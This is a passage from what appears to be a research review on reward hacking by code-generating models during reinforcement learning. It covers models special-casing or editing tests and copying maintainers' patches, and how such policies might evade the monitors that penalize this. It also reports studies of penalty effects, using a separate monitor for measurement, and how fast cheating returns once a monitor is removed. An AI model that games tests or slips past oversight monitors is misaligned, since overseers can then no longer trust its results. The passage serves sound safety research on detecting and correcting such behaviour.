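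So evasion is possible but not inevitable, at least over a few hundred steps. The difference probably depends on how hard it is to change what the monitor measures without also changing the behaviour. A policy can special-case a test while choosing different words, but it can't as easily avoid the computations or program structure that special-casing involves. This is only a guess based on a handful of detectors. The experiments also used small models and short problems, and Chambon and colleagues' training run was nearly 30 times as long as the longest of them. A more capable policy that trains for longer has more chances to find a way to evade the monitor.

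While Jiang and colleagues' failed detector was missing the shortcuts, HackTrace, which wasn't used in that run's reward, flagged 96% of them. A developer can therefore use one monitor for the penalty and keep another, based on different evidence, only for measurement. If their results start to diverge, the policy may be learning to get past the first. Using the second monitor to choose between checkpoints makes it somewhat less independent, but much less so than using it to compute thousands of rewards would.

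A low rate of cheating doesn't protect a model once the monitor is gone. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model in the benchmark exploited its flaw in fewer than one answer in 1,000, or about one every four steps at 256 answers a step. Within 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct answers. A corrected model with a similarly low rate, close to zero, could probably relearn to cheat just as quickly if training continued with the flaw but without the monitor. The monitor therefore has to stay in place as long as the flaw does. If the developer knows what the flaw is, removing it is safer, and the baseline model trained without it hardly ever cheated.

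### Less cheating and better code

Stopping a policy from cheating can improve its code, because honest attempts then earn the reward. HackTrace provides the best evidence of this. Before reinforcement learning, 17% of the model's programs passed the visible tests honestly when it could edit those tests. Training without a penalty lowered this to 5–8%, and training with a strong penalty raised it to 27–32%. The problems weren't the same before and after, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the penalty did more than undo the harm from cheating.

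However, over 40% of the programs that passed the visible tests without cheating still failed the hidden tests. A penalty for cheating can't correct ordinary mistakes that the visible tests miss.

Strong penalties may also hurt performance later in training. The version of HackTrace with the lowest cheating share produced 30.8% honest passes in the first 120 steps but 19.9% between steps 260 and 360, though the later figure may come from fewer runs. If the decline is real, the policy was avoiding the penalty while getting worse at the task, and a developer who tracked only the cheating rate would have missed the decline.

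In the Qwen run, stopping the model from copying the maintainers' patches could even worsen the code it submits for the benchmark's old bugs, because those patches are probably at least as readable as anything the model would write itself.

None of these studies reports the measurements needed to settle such questions. The Qwen team used tests and its monitor's flags, Jiang and colleagues used tests and a language-model judge, and *Steering RL Training* used tests. The private scores in Zhao and colleagues' study of retrospection measured speed and performance on further test cases. No study checked whether the corrected models wrote code that was more secure or easier to change, and none had maintainers review the patches. Human ratings of web pages in *The Verification Horizon* did improve, but after the team selected training examples with its interactive judge, not after it penalized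 shortcuts. Robeyns and Aitchison's annotators preferred code from the model trained with a quality score, but that experiment added a new goal to the reward and didn't correct cheating.

Maintainers could review patches from a monitored and an unmonitored run without knowing which run each came from. Reliably detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 30% to 40% would require about 350 patches from each model, more than twice as many reviews in total as in METR's study.
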